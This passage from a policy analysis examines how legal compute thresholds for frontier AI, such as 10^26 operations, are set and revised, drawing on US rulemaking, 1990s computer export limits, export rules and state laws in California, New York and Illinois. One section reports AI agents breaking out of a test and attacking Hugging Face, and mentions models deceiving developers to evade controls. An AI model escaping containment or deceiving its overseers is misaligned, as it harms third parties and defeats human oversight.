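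An agency enforcing a domestic AI safety law could rely less on the exceptions to notice and comment. The law's thresholds would seldom involve foreign affairs, and courts read "good cause" narrowly. An agency that has left a threshold unchanged for two years will struggle to convince a judge that it could not wait for comments. It would have a better argument if AI capabilities had jumped suddenly.

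### Old statutes after *Loper Bright*

Congress had not passed a general frontier AI law by December 2026, so federal agencies have had to work with statutes written for other purposes. The Supreme Court made that riskier in June 2024 with *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Fishing companies had challenged a rule that made herring boats pay for the government observers they carried, a charge the fisheries statute did not clearly allow. Since *Chevron* in 1984, judges had accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable. The Court overruled *Chevron*, so judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, although they may find the agency's view persuasive.

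Congress can still delegate to agencies after *Loper Bright*. The Court accepted that a statute can tell an agency to define a term, or can give it latitude with a word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". A judge then checks that the agency stayed within that authority and gave proper reasons. The decision would therefore do little to weaken a new law telling the Commerce Department to define "frontier model" by rule and to update the definition. The department would be more vulnerable to legal challenge if it claimed this power under a law that predates the technology.

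### How long rules take

GAO took its 16 rules at random from the major and other significant rules that eight offices in four agencies had completed between January 2006 and May 2008. From the start of work to the final rule, they took just over four years on average, with a range from about one year to nearly fourteen. The averages by agency were far apart:

| Agency | Average time |
|---|---|
| Securities and Exchange Commission | Just over 1 year |
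| Department of Transportation | Just over 3 years |
| Environmental Protection Agency | 5½ years |
| Food and Drug Administration | 7 years |

GAO studied only four rules from each agency and warns that the sample is not representative. The sample also excludes rules that agencies had abandoned or were still writing, so it may understate the delay. For most of the 16 rules, agencies took at least as long to reach a proposal as to get from the proposal to a final rule. Estimates that count from a later starting point are shorter. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) cites an estimate from the advocacy group Public Citizen that an economically significant rule takes about two and a half years, counted from the day it first appears on the government's regulatory agenda.

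In 1992, the legal scholar Thomas McGarity gave the best-known explanation for such delays. He argued that rulemaking had "ossified" because Congress, presidents and courts had each added demands for analysis and justification. According to the Cato Institute's *Embracing Ossification*, he argued that agencies responded by making policy through means other than rules. The European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models seem to avoid slow rulemaking in the same way.

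*Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (Yackee and Yackee, 2010) tested whether procedure slows agencies down, using data on all active federal rule-writing agencies from 1983 to 2006. It found that agencies issued many rules, fairly quickly, and that procedural constraints might even speed rules up, though this effect could fade or reverse as a proposal aged. *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Yackee and Yackee, 2012) examined rules from 1950 to 1990 and again found mixed and fairly weak evidence of serious, widespread ossification. An earlier study of 150 Environmental Protection Agency rules, published in 1992 and described in The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012), found hardly any association between White House review and how long a rule took.

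*Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, from the GW Regulatory Studies Center, objects that this research lacks a sound standard for judging when rulemaking takes too long. It proposes relying on the many people with expertise in particular agencies, who say that ossification causes serious problems. Their testimony is useful, but people who want their agency to do more have an interest in blaming procedure.

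A simpler reason for caution is that most rules are routine. GAO counted more than 7,000 federal rules over the period it studied, and only 139 of them, about 2%, were major. Agencies could be quick on average and still take years over the few costly rules. So the Yackees' findings are compatible with the seven-year drug and food rules that GAO reported.

How long an agency would take to change an AI threshold depends on whether it is raising or lowering it. Raising the threshold to exempt older models would probably resemble a routine rule, because the affected companies would welcome it. Lowering it to cover small but dangerous models would probably take longer, because it would regulate companies with money to spend on comments and lawsuits.

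Congress can speed up rulemaking somewhat by setting deadlines. *A Race for the Regs*, a study of federal rulemaking from 1997 to 2014, found that agencies finish rules sooner when one party controls both Congress and the presidency, and that statutory deadlines accelerate this further. A deadline for revisiting a compute threshold would be easy to include in a new law, but the study suggests it would work less well under divided government.

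### Export limits on fast computers

The United States has already spent years updating a legal threshold for computing power. During the 1990s it restricted exports of high-performance computers because they could help other countries design nuclear weapons, break codes or manage a battlefield. The government measured a computer's speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. A training-compute threshold counts total operations instead, but both thresholds are proxies for danger that lose their meaning as hardware improves.

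From 1996, when the country tiers began, the limits below applied to exports to Tier 3 countries, including China, Russia, India and Pakistan. Exporters needed a licence for anything above the limit. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2003) traces most of the changes.

| In force from | Limit in MTOPS |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 (before country tiers) |
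| 1994 | 1,500 (before country tiers) |
| January 1996 | 7,000 for civilian users; 2,000 for military users |
| August 1999 | 12,300 civilian; 2,000 military, rising to 6,500 in early 2000 |
| Early 2000 | 20,000 civilian; 6,500 military, rising to 12,500 in August |
| October 2000 | 28,000 for all users |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| March 2002 | 190,000 |
| April 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops, a new metric |

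The civilian limit did not change for three and a half years after January 1996. Officials then raised it five times in 31 months. From January 1996 to March 2002 it grew about 27-fold, an average of one doubling roughly every 15 months. The Federal Register's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) repeats a commitment from July 1999 to review the policy every six months, far more often than any review the AI Act requires.

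Congress slowed part of this down on purpose. After evidence emerged that American computers were reaching weapons laboratories in Russia and China, the defence authorisation act for 1998 required exporters to give advance notice before shipping any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country. The president could raise that level, but only six months after justifying the change to Congress. President Clinton sent such a notice in July 1999, so the 6,500 MTOPS level could not take effect until early 2000. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that by 2001 most new desktop computers ran at between 2,000 and 6,000 MTOPS. Without the change, officials would have been processing notices about ordinary office machines.

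Congress later cut the wait for a new threshold to 60 days but kept it at 120 days for moving a country out of Tier 3. In February 2006, President Bush sent Congress one report covering both a new threshold and Bulgaria's move to a less restrictive tier. The threshold changed on 24 April, but Bulgaria had to wait until 3 June.

The record shows that officials can keep revising a threshold, but it is less reassuring about how they choose one. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) found that the justification for going from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS focused on how widely available the computers were, and GAO called for a more thorough analysis. It had complained earlier that the Clinton administration had not determined which military uses mattered at each performance level. The 190,000 figure reportedly matched a popular server with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors. In effect, officials were basing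 the limit on what American companies wanted to sell. That may have been sensible where foreign buyers could get the same machines elsewhere, but it did not establish how much danger a 190,000-MTOPS computer posed.

Every change to the general limit in the table also loosened the controls, which the industry wanted. An AI regulator would have the same industry support when raising a threshold, but could not expect it when lowering one.

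#### Replacing the metric

Changing what the law measured took much longer. A study for the Commerce and Defense departments concluded in November 1995 that MTOPS had become a poor benchmark. People could link ordinary processors to do much of what a supercomputer did, and no limit on single machines could prevent that. By spring 2001, GAO, a Pentagon advisory board and a Washington think tank had each recommended abandoning MTOPS, but they did not agree on a replacement. Some supporters of the old measure said that an imperfect benchmark was better than none, and MTOPS remained in use for another five years.

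The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) finally made the switch. The bureau is the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. The new formula takes each processor's peak speed in high-precision arithmetic, multiplies it by a weight and adds up the results:

adjusted peak performance = sum of (weight × peak speed in teraflops),

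where a teraflop is a trillion floating-point operations per second. The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, the specialised kind in many supercomputers of the time, and 0.3 for others. The limit of 0.75 therefore allowed about 0.83 teraflops of vector processing but 2.5 teraflops of ordinary processing. With the weights, officials could go on controlling the machines that mattered most for weapons work while releasing clusters that anyone could build.

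The Defense and Energy departments had tested alternatives in 2004. The United States then needed agreement from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 countries that coordinate their export controls, and got it in December 2005. By then the old rule was producing very few licence applications. The bureau expected applications for these computers to fall by about 90%, or six applications over six months.

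The 2006 rule also dealt with an outdated provision that exempted computers at or below 500 MTOPS from a requirement to notify Congress before certain exports. The main control level had risen above 500 MTOPS years earlier, so no controlled computer could still qualify for the exemption. The bureau admitted that it had "repeatedly overlooked" the figure during earlier updates. Anyone updating a frontier AI law has to find every figure tied to its threshold, because these laws tend to copy one threshold into several provisions or derive others from it, as the Commission's guidelines do with a third of 10^25.

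Bommasani and colleagues' distinction between changing a value and changing a metric fits this history well. Once officials began regular reviews in 1999, changing the value took months, but changing the metric took more than ten years from the first official study, even though an agency could do so without a new statute.

AI chips provide a faster example. In October 2022 the bureau issued an interim final rule restricting exports of advanced chips to China based on both their processing speed and the speed of the links between them. Nvidia responded with versions whose slower links put them outside the rule. A year later, the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the link-speed test with one based on a chip's processing performance, both in total and per unit of area. The bureau tightened the rule against the wishes of the largest chip company,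 and it could do so within about a year partly because the foreign-affairs exemption let it skip the proposal stage.

### The origin of 10^26

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that required developers to report on their most powerful models. They had to describe planned and ongoing training, how they protected the models from theft, and the results of safety tests. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that allows the government to collect information from industry.

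The order applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. It did not explain either figure. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, the leading model of the time, used about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the general threshold. The Center for Data Innovation notes that no model on the market had crossed 10^26, and sees no strong technical basis for the number. The most likely reason for choosing it is that it was the first round number safely above every model on the market, so the duty would begin with the next generation. The much lower biological threshold suggests that the drafters also considered danger.

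Large computing clusters had a separate reporting threshold of 10^20 operations per second. At 40% of its theoretical speed, a cluster of that size would need about a month to perform 10^26 operations. The two figures are consistent, although the order didn't state this either.

The drafters meant the 10^26 threshold to apply only until the Commerce Department defined the technical conditions for reporting. The order required the department to define those conditions and update them regularly. This was the delegation that supporters of agency rulemaking want, except that it came from the president instead of Congress.

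The Bureau of Industry and Security published its proposed reporting rule on 11 September 2024, more than ten months after the order. The rule would have required developers to report every quarter if they were training, or planned to train within six months, a model using more than 10^26 operations. The bureau took comments for a month. It had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. According to the Center for Data Innovation, the first model to pass the threshold was xAI's Grok 3, released the following month.

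The order had lasted less than fifteen months. A final rule would have been harder to remove than a proposal, but Congress can disapprove rules issued in the last months of an outgoing administration. To avoid that risk, the bureau would probably have needed to finish the rule by the summer of 2024, when it had not yet published the proposal.

### The diffusion rule

The bureau moved faster on its next AI measure, the AI diffusion rule. It published this as an interim final rule, without first proposing it, five days before Biden left office. The rule would have required licences for exports of advanced AI chips worldwide, with lighter conditions for close allies. Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* notes that it would also have imposed the first export controls on model weights. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who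 has them can run the model.

The weights control applied to models trained with at least 10^26 operations, but not to models whose weights were public. If developers released a public model more powerful than some closed ones, the control would automatically stop covering those weaker closed models. A relative threshold made sense here because restricting exports of a weaker model achieves little when anybody can download a stronger one.

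Nobody found out how well the AI Diffusion Rule would work. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but on 13 May the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that it would not enforce the rule, and promised a formal repeal and a replacement (*Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025).

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in a press release that it would stop enforcing its AI chip export rule, but the repeal took eighteen months, and the rule remained in the regulations until then. Export Compliance Daily's *State of BIS AI Chip Controls Is Incredibly Unclear Industry Officials Say* (2025) quotes the trade consultant Felice Laird as saying at a June meeting, "Either fix it or don't." She would have advised a client to comply with the rule as published. Pillsbury, a law firm, describes a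 later opinion in which the Government Accountability Office found that the decision not to enforce was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress. Tom's Hardware's *US govt revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* reports that the bureau sent a draft replacement to the White House for review in late February 2026 and then abandoned it.

The formal repeal came in another interim final rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists the control on model weights among the repealed parts. The new rule also requires a licence for chips going to data centres that provide more than a set amount of computing power to Chinese companies, even if the chips never enter China. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing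 performance, equivalent to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a 2022 model. Companies had to comply three days after the text became public, and may comment until 19 January 2027.

The bureau's power to do this is doubtful. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau used to advise companies that providing computing power was a service outside its regulations, and had lobbied for a bill to extend its authority to remote access. It then acted without the bill. After *Loper Bright*, a judge would not have to defer to the bureau's new reading. But the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts these rules from the usual form of judicial review, so a challenger would have trouble getting a judge to rule on that reading.

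The episode also weakens the claim that delegation hands technical questions to technical staff. WilmerHale quotes the bureau's announcement, which describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Presidents have unusually direct influence over export control, so a more independent regulator might behave differently.

### Why the computer limits lasted

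Biden's order and the diffusion rule were quick to make because neither needed Congress or public comment. A new president could end them just as easily. Full notice and comment would have given the diffusion rule only partial protection. An agency that repeals such a rule has to repeat the procedure and justify the change, but courts rarely order an agency to enforce a rule in the meantime.

The computer export limits survived for longer, partly because exporters liked each revision, which gave a new administration little cause to attack the system. The 1998 authorisation act also prevented a president from dropping the limits. Congress required a limit but left the number to the executive, subject to a waiting period, so the number could change every few months. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that in January 2001 Clinton said he favoured ending the controls on high-performance computers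 because no meaningful standard for them remained. He kept them because the statute required it, raised the limit to 85,000 MTOPS and recommended that his successor ask Congress for repeal.

No federal statute did the same for the reporting duty in Biden's order. The 10^26 figure remained in use after the order ended mainly because California, New York and Illinois copied it into their own laws.

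## The case for keeping definitions with the legislature: California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 places its heaviest duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, a threshold that an earlier draft set at $100 million. The choice between these figures depends on how much work the state should demand of a mid-sized company and how much risk the public should accept from it, which no study of AI models could settle. People who want legislatures to keep control of definitions think most decisions about coverage depend on similar judgments. They think experts can estimate how much compute a dangerous model needs, but elected members should decide who has to take precautions, and voters should be able to vote those members out if they decide badly.

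The EU's experience supports keeping definitions with the legislature. An official who updates the AI Act's 10^25 threshold also has to choose between singling out the frontier and catching every dangerous model, a choice that Parliament and Council never clearly made. Definitions in statute can also last longer. President Biden's executive order has been revoked, but its 10^26 threshold is now in state statutes, which no governor can repeal alone.

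A legislature can also tailor duties to the companies they cover. If a new definition would cover smaller firms, legislators can give those firms lighter duties in the same bill. California did this in SB 53, which requires much less of frontier developers below the revenue threshold.

### From annual regulations to annual advice

In little more than a year, California legislators tried three ways of keeping a definition current. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which both chambers passed in August 2024, would have delegated the job to an agency. As sent to the governor, the bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. It also covered models made by fine-tuning one of these, meaning training it further on new data, with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million. From January 2027, the state's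 Government Operations Agency would have set both compute figures by annual regulation, subject to approval by a new Board of Frontier Models. If the agency missed the date, the original figures would have stayed in force until it acted.

The cost figures stayed in the statute and could change only with inflation, which would have limited the agency. An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 10^15 operations a second at its theoretical peak. If a developer rents such chips for $2 an hour and runs them at 40% of that speed, training a model with 10^26 operations takes about 70 million chip-hours and costs about $140 million, so the bill covers the model. On chips that do three times as much work per dollar, the same training costs less than $50 million and the bill doesn't cover the model. Lowering the compute figure would not have brought it under the bill, because it would still have failed the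 cost test.

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September. He objected that it focused on the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and wrote that any effective framework "needs to keep pace with the technology itself". Yet SB 53, which he signed a year later, uses the same 10^26 figure and has a weaker mechanism for keeping pace. It differs mainly in imposing much lighter duties.

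SB 53 started as a bill to protect whistleblowers at AI companies, and the state Senate passed it in that form in May 2025, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025). By July, Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the earlier SB 1047, had added duties for developers. July and September analyses by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) show what happened next to the power over definitions.

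In the July version, the Attorney General could redefine "large developer" by regulation from January 2027 and update the definition every year. This power was broader than the one in SB 1047, since the Attorney General could replace compute with another metric. But the definition had to apply to well-resourced developers at the frontier. If the Attorney General concluded that developers with fewer resources, or ones well behind the frontier, might also create substantial catastrophic risk, the office had to send the Legislature a proposal and could add those developers only after legislators passed a new law.

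Legislators removed the power in amendments of 5 September 2025. The September analysis lists this among several changes intended "to address opposition concerns". Legislators also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, dropped a requirement for independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet had said they would oppose the bill unless legislators amended it. The committee held its hearing on 11 September, and its staff warned that some advocates might not have had time to respond to the new text.

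| Version | Who could change the coverage | What they could change |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, August 2024 | Government Operations Agency, with the new board's approval | The compute figures, but not the cost figures |
| SB 53, July 2025 | Attorney General | The definition of "large developer", as long as it applied to well-resourced developers at the frontier |
| SB 53, as signed | The Legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology | Anything, by passing a new law |

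Legislators kept control of the definition as part of a bargain to limit the bill's reach. This suggests that some supporters of legislative control value it because it makes the law harder to expand, though it doesn't refute the democratic argument.

### California's annual review

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The California Department of Technology must review three of its definitions every year:

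- A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model is, roughly, a general-purpose model that people can adapt to many tasks.
- A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained a frontier model, or started to, and has used or intends to use that much compute on it.
- A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

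The compute count includes fine-tuning and other later training, so a developer can't stay below the threshold by moving work out of the main training run. It doesn't include the compute a model uses to answer questions. The definition of a frontier developer appears to protect companies that adapt someone else's model. A start-up that fine-tunes an open model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations is working on a frontier model, but it becomes a frontier developer only if its own training passes 10^26 operations. SB 1047 would have covered the start-up if its fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

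The review provision, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, gives each definition a target. "Frontier model" should apply to models at the frontier of AI development, "frontier developer" to developers at that frontier, and "large frontier developer" to those with ample resources. California's legislators therefore settled a question that EU legislators left open in Article 51(3). As long as the best models use more and more compute, the target for "frontier model" favours raising the compute threshold.

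The September analysis, however, gives a reason to lower the threshold, which is that developers may come to need less compute to build a model capable of catastrophic harm. A lower threshold would fit the statute if developers were reaching the frontier itself with less compute, but would fit it poorly if the aim were to catch dangerous models well behind the frontier.

The department must take five factors into account:

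1. similar thresholds in international standards and in federal law, guidance or regulations
2. the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies
3. how far developers can tell, before they train or deploy a model, whether the definition will cover them
4. how complex it is to determine who is covered
5. how easily outsiders can verify the answer

The July draft gave the Attorney General much the same list. The third and fourth factors favour compute over capability tests, because a developer knows its planned compute in advance but can't test a model that doesn't exist yet. Compute meets the fifth factor less well, since frontier developers seldom publish their figures. None of the five factors concerns how dangerous a model is. The department can still consider danger, because it must assess recent evidence relevant to the law's purposes, and the committee's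 staff expected that it could recommend definitions based on capabilities. But if it recommended such a definition, it would have to explain why it had accepted a less predictable and more complex test.

Under the first factor, the department must align its recommendations with any definition in a federal law or regulation, as far as this is consistent with SB 53's purposes. Congress had not enacted one by December 2026. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft, the Great American AI Act, in June. Its definition matches California's, according to the Center for Data Innovation, so aligning with it would change nothing. The draft would also override certain state laws on AI development for three years, according to Mondaq's *Congress And State Lawmakers Are Racing To Keep Up With AI* (2026). A bill that Obernolte drafted in July, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER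 Act* (2026), has its own definitions section.

A federal compute threshold could also come from the National Security Agency. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes an executive order in which President Trump set up a voluntary regime for frontier models and left the threshold to the agency's director. California's department would probably have to consider that threshold as federal guidance, but would probably not have to adopt it, because a threshold in a voluntary regime is unlikely to count as a federal law or regulation.

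The department must produce its first report by 1 January 2027 and another every year after that. It accepted public comments through an online form until 1 June 2026. The state's register of agency reports, the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed no filing in August 2026. Neither the report nor the comments appear to have been made public by December, so it isn't known what the department will recommend.

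### One threshold in three states

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and the governor signed it that December. The Center for Data Innovation reports that the original version combined a threshold similar to California's with a minimum compute cost of $100 million. It also covered distilled models, which are small models trained on the outputs of larger ones. In March 2026, legislators removed the cost and distillation provisions and adopted California's language.

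Removing the cost floor extends the law to developers that pass 10^26 operations on cheap hardware, but removing the distillation provision leaves out small models that inherit many of a frontier model's abilities. The second change probably matters more, because distillation is one of the main ways to get dangerous capabilities out of a small training run.

Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. It uses the same 10^26 and $500 million revenue thresholds as California. According to the National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), a ban on false statements and a duty to file annual disclosures begin on 1 January 2027, and requirements for safety frameworks, transparency reports, incident reports and independent audits begin a year later. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to an April 2026 article on Mondaq. The 10^26 threshold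 will be more than four years old when Illinois's main duties begin.

California also seems unusual in reviewing its definitions. National Law Review notes that Illinois requires developers to review their own safety frameworks every year, but neither it nor Mondaq mentions a requirement that the state review the threshold. The Center for Data Innovation compares the state laws with the AI Act and names only California's when it discusses regular reassessment. Without reviews of their own, New York and Illinois would have to rely on legislators noticing a problem, or on California's report.

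The California, New York and Illinois laws, now in force or about to take effect, share a compute threshold that a president's staff had meant as a stopgap and never explained. If coverage is a political choice, one might expect three legislatures to choose differently. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from CSIS, another Washington think tank, found that US states disagreed on key definitions and on scope, but its comparison included bills and ran only to June 2026. The three states have experimented with duties but not with the threshold. Illinois, for example, required annual independent audits, which California had dropped.

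States have good reason to copy each other's threshold, since a common one spares developers from tracking several. OpenAI endorsed SB 315 and published a governance framework designed to match all three laws. But a common threshold is harder to raise, because each law applies to any developer whose models people in that state can use. If California raised its threshold to 10^27, a developer whose largest model used 5 × 10^26 operations would gain little, because New York and Illinois would still cover it. All three legislatures would have to act before it was free of these duties. If one state lowered its threshold instead, the change would reach developers everywhere at once.

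This gives any one state more power to tighten the rules than to relax them. The target in California's review favours raising the threshold over time, so the revision the department is most likely to recommend requires three states to agree.

### Advice, votes and the calendar

In its annual review, California's Department of Technology can only make recommendations. The Legislature doesn't have to vote on them, hold a hearing or explain why it has done nothing. Some commentary overstates what the review can do. Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) credits the department with "broader regulatory authority" than New York's law provided. *From Veto to Victory*, by the law firm BCLP, says the review ensures the regulation stays current.

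*California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), by Orrick, another law firm, describes the process accurately but optimistically, calling the law "designed to evolve". Orrick expects the main problem to be scope creep, as cheaper computing brings more developers over the threshold. In *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation likes the law's narrow scope but also worries about models the threshold misses. It says that algorithmic efficiency has often doubled every 16 months, so legislators will have to update the threshold repeatedly, and it questions whether yearly recommendations will be enough. The Institute for Law & AI had likewise warned, in its comments on an early version of the California Report (*Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, 2025), that numerical thresholds are especially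 likely to become obsolete.

The legislative calendar adds to the delay. An ordinary California bill takes effect on the following 1 January. In 2026, the session ended on 31 August and the governor had until 30 September to sign or veto bills, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026). Legislators passed several AI laws that year, including SB 813 on independent verification of AI systems, which CBS News describes in *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. But the department's first report wasn't due until four months after the session ended, so a bill based on it would ordinarily take effect in January 2028.

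Legislators can avoid the wait by passing an urgency measure, which takes effect immediately but needs two-thirds of each chamber. The Senate passed the whistleblower version of SB 53 by 37–0, but two-thirds would be harder to get for a contested change to the threshold.

The choice of adviser is also odd. The Department of Technology's main job is to approve and oversee the state government's own IT projects. SB 53 sends incident reports and summaries of developers' internal risk assessments to the Office of Emergency Services, which may share the incident reports with other departments but doesn't have to. The people recommending a definition may therefore know less about frontier models than others in the state government. SB 1047 would have made its Board of Frontier Models independent of the department.

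#### A definition outside the review

The first definition in SB 53 to come under pressure was one the department does not have to review. The law requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", but the loss of control of a model counts as one only if it causes death or bodily injury. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In an executive order that September, Newsom asked for expert advice on updating the definition to include such incidents, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026).

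SB 53's July 2025 draft would also have covered a loss of control that damaged "rights in money or property". Legislators removed that before passing the bill, so the narrower wording was their choice, and an annual report on compute thresholds would not have corrected it. The law separately requires reports when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a material increase in catastrophic risk.

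Newsom gave his experts two months. In November they delivered recommendations that went well beyond definitions, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). A governor can get advice quickly, but turning it into law still takes a bill, a majority and usually a wait until January.

#### How much a late update matters

AEI and the Carnegie Endowment, another think tank, reason differently about this delay. AEI's argument for starting with transparency implies that a late update does limited harm. SB 53 requires developers to publish their methods and follow them but doesn't prescribe particular tests, so developers can improve their methods as models change without waiting for the Legislature. This is a good defence of the duties, but it applies only to companies within the definition. A developer below the threshold has no such duties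 under SB 53, and whether it is covered depends on the sort of fixed rule that AEI says cannot keep up.

Carnegie's *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026) puts more weight on the initial choice of whom to cover, listing it among the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risks "for years to come". The report is favorable to SB 53, and one of its writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, co-led the working group whose recommendations the law partly follows. The report describes the law as a first step that will produce evidence for later policy. But if early choices about coverage last for years, the evidence may accumulate much faster than legislators act on it.

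### Accountability and predictability

A supporter of legislative control can argue that the process is slow but predictable. Under California's ordinary calendar, developers know by the autumn whether the definition will change in January, and they can assume it won't change again for a year. The European Commission can propose a new EU threshold at any time, although its procedure also gives several months' notice.

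Slow revision also does little harm when the law covers too many developers. A frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue has to publish a short transparency report with each new model, giving basic facts such as its release date, languages and intended uses. It must also report critical incidents and respect whistleblowers' rights. Few companies able to pay for 10^26 operations would find this a heavy burden, even if the threshold stayed too low for two years and some of the paperwork was unnecessary.

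Slow revision is more dangerous when the law fails to cover a developer. If a company builds a dangerous model with 10^25 operations and trains nothing larger, SB 53 doesn't require it to publish a safety framework or report an incident. If the legislature took two years to change the definition, the state could go that long without learning of a serious problem. Slow revision would give that company predictability too, but it would put the public at risk.

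Accountability works best when legislators vote. A member who votes to raise the threshold has a record that voters can judge, but if no bill comes to a vote, nobody has to answer for keeping the old threshold. The annual report helps a little, because a published recommendation makes it harder for legislators to claim ignorance. Legislators could also commit to voting on each recommendation before the session ends.

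Legislatures have also moved quickly. California turned a whistleblower bill into a signed frontier AI law in about four months, and New York rewrote its definitions about three months after the governor signed the RAISE Act. The European Commission, by contrast, has apparently never used its power to update the EU threshold, and such a power is of little use if officials don't want to use it. But legislators in California and New York were finishing new laws while lobbyists, journalists and the governors were paying attention. New York's amendments also came before the act had begun to apply, so they are weak evidence of how fast legislators would correct an established rule that had fallen out of date.

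In February 2026, Wiener said it was too soon to judge SB 53, which had been in force for only a month, but he also recommended it as a national standard (Broadband Breakfast, *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*, 2026). A federal version of SB 53 with the same annual review would send the resulting advice to Congress, which would have to pass a new statute for each change. Congress has not yet passed a general law on frontier AI, so it would be a poor choice for making routine updates.

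The July 2025 draft of SB 53 seems a better compromise than the version that became law. It would have let the Attorney General update the definition as the frontier moved, without a bill, while any extension to smaller or less advanced developers would still have needed a vote by legislators. This would have answered most of the democratic objection to delegation, because officials would have been pursuing an aim legislators had chosen. However, developers of small, dangerous models would have stayed outside the law until the Legislature acted.

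## The case for definitions and duties that need no updating

Delegated acts, agency rules and new statutes are all ways to update a frontier AI law when its wording goes out of date. Some lawyers and AI policy researchers think better drafting can avoid most of this work. Courts have applied the duty to take reasonable care to steam engines, cars and software without anyone amending it, because what counts as reasonable depends on the circumstances. A frontier AI law could likewise refer to the best models of the day or to the companies that build them. The law would then already cover a new model when it appeared, with almost no revision lag.

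Drafters give up some certainty when they write definitions and duties that need no updating. A developer can check a fixed number against its own records, but it may need a regulator or a court to interpret a general phrase. How much certainty is lost depends on whether drafters set a threshold relative to the frontier, regulate companies instead of models, define models by what they can do, or leave developers to write the detailed rules.

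### Thresholds relative to the frontier

The AI Act has a relative threshold as well as a fixed one. Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced" general-purpose models. Under Article 51, any model with such capabilities is classified as posing systemic risk. Exceeding the fixed threshold of 10^25 only creates a presumption that a model has them.

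Suppose a company trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, using 5 × 10^24 FLOP, and the small model equals the year's best on every major test. Its training used half the fixed compute threshold, but the model still belongs in the systemic-risk class, and Article 52 appears to oblige the company to notify the Commission. The standard rises as the best models improve, so nobody has to amend it.

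It is hard to prove that a model matches the leaders, because the Act doesn't specify how close it must come or which tests count, and a model may beat them at coding while trailing them in biology. If the company stays silent, the Commission has to find the model, test it and defend the result. In practice, classification relies mostly on the fixed number, because a developer can apply it on its own.

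Researchers have proposed a relative threshold that is easier to calculate. It would cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run to date. If the largest run used 5 × 10^26 operations, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25, and Llama 3.1, at about 3.8 × 10^25, would fall below it. If another company then trained a model with 4 × 10^27 operations, the threshold would rise to 4 × 10^26, and the law would no longer cover an unchanged model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations that it had covered before.

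Developers seldom publish their training compute, so a company could not calculate this threshold itself. A regulator could collect the figures in confidence and publish the threshold once a year. An official would again be setting a number, but would only have to calculate it, with no policy choice to make and little reason to delay.

The complaint that a relative threshold measures rank rather than danger is harder to answer. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon, it can still do so after five better models have come out. Supporters can reply that a relative threshold is meant for risks nobody has identified yet, which are most likely to appear first in the most advanced models. That is a good reason to study those models closely, but it doesn't justify exempting older ones from every duty. A legislature could use the relative threshold for testing and reporting, and keep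 any model with a known dangerous capability under the law until its developer showed that the danger had passed.

### Regulating companies instead of models

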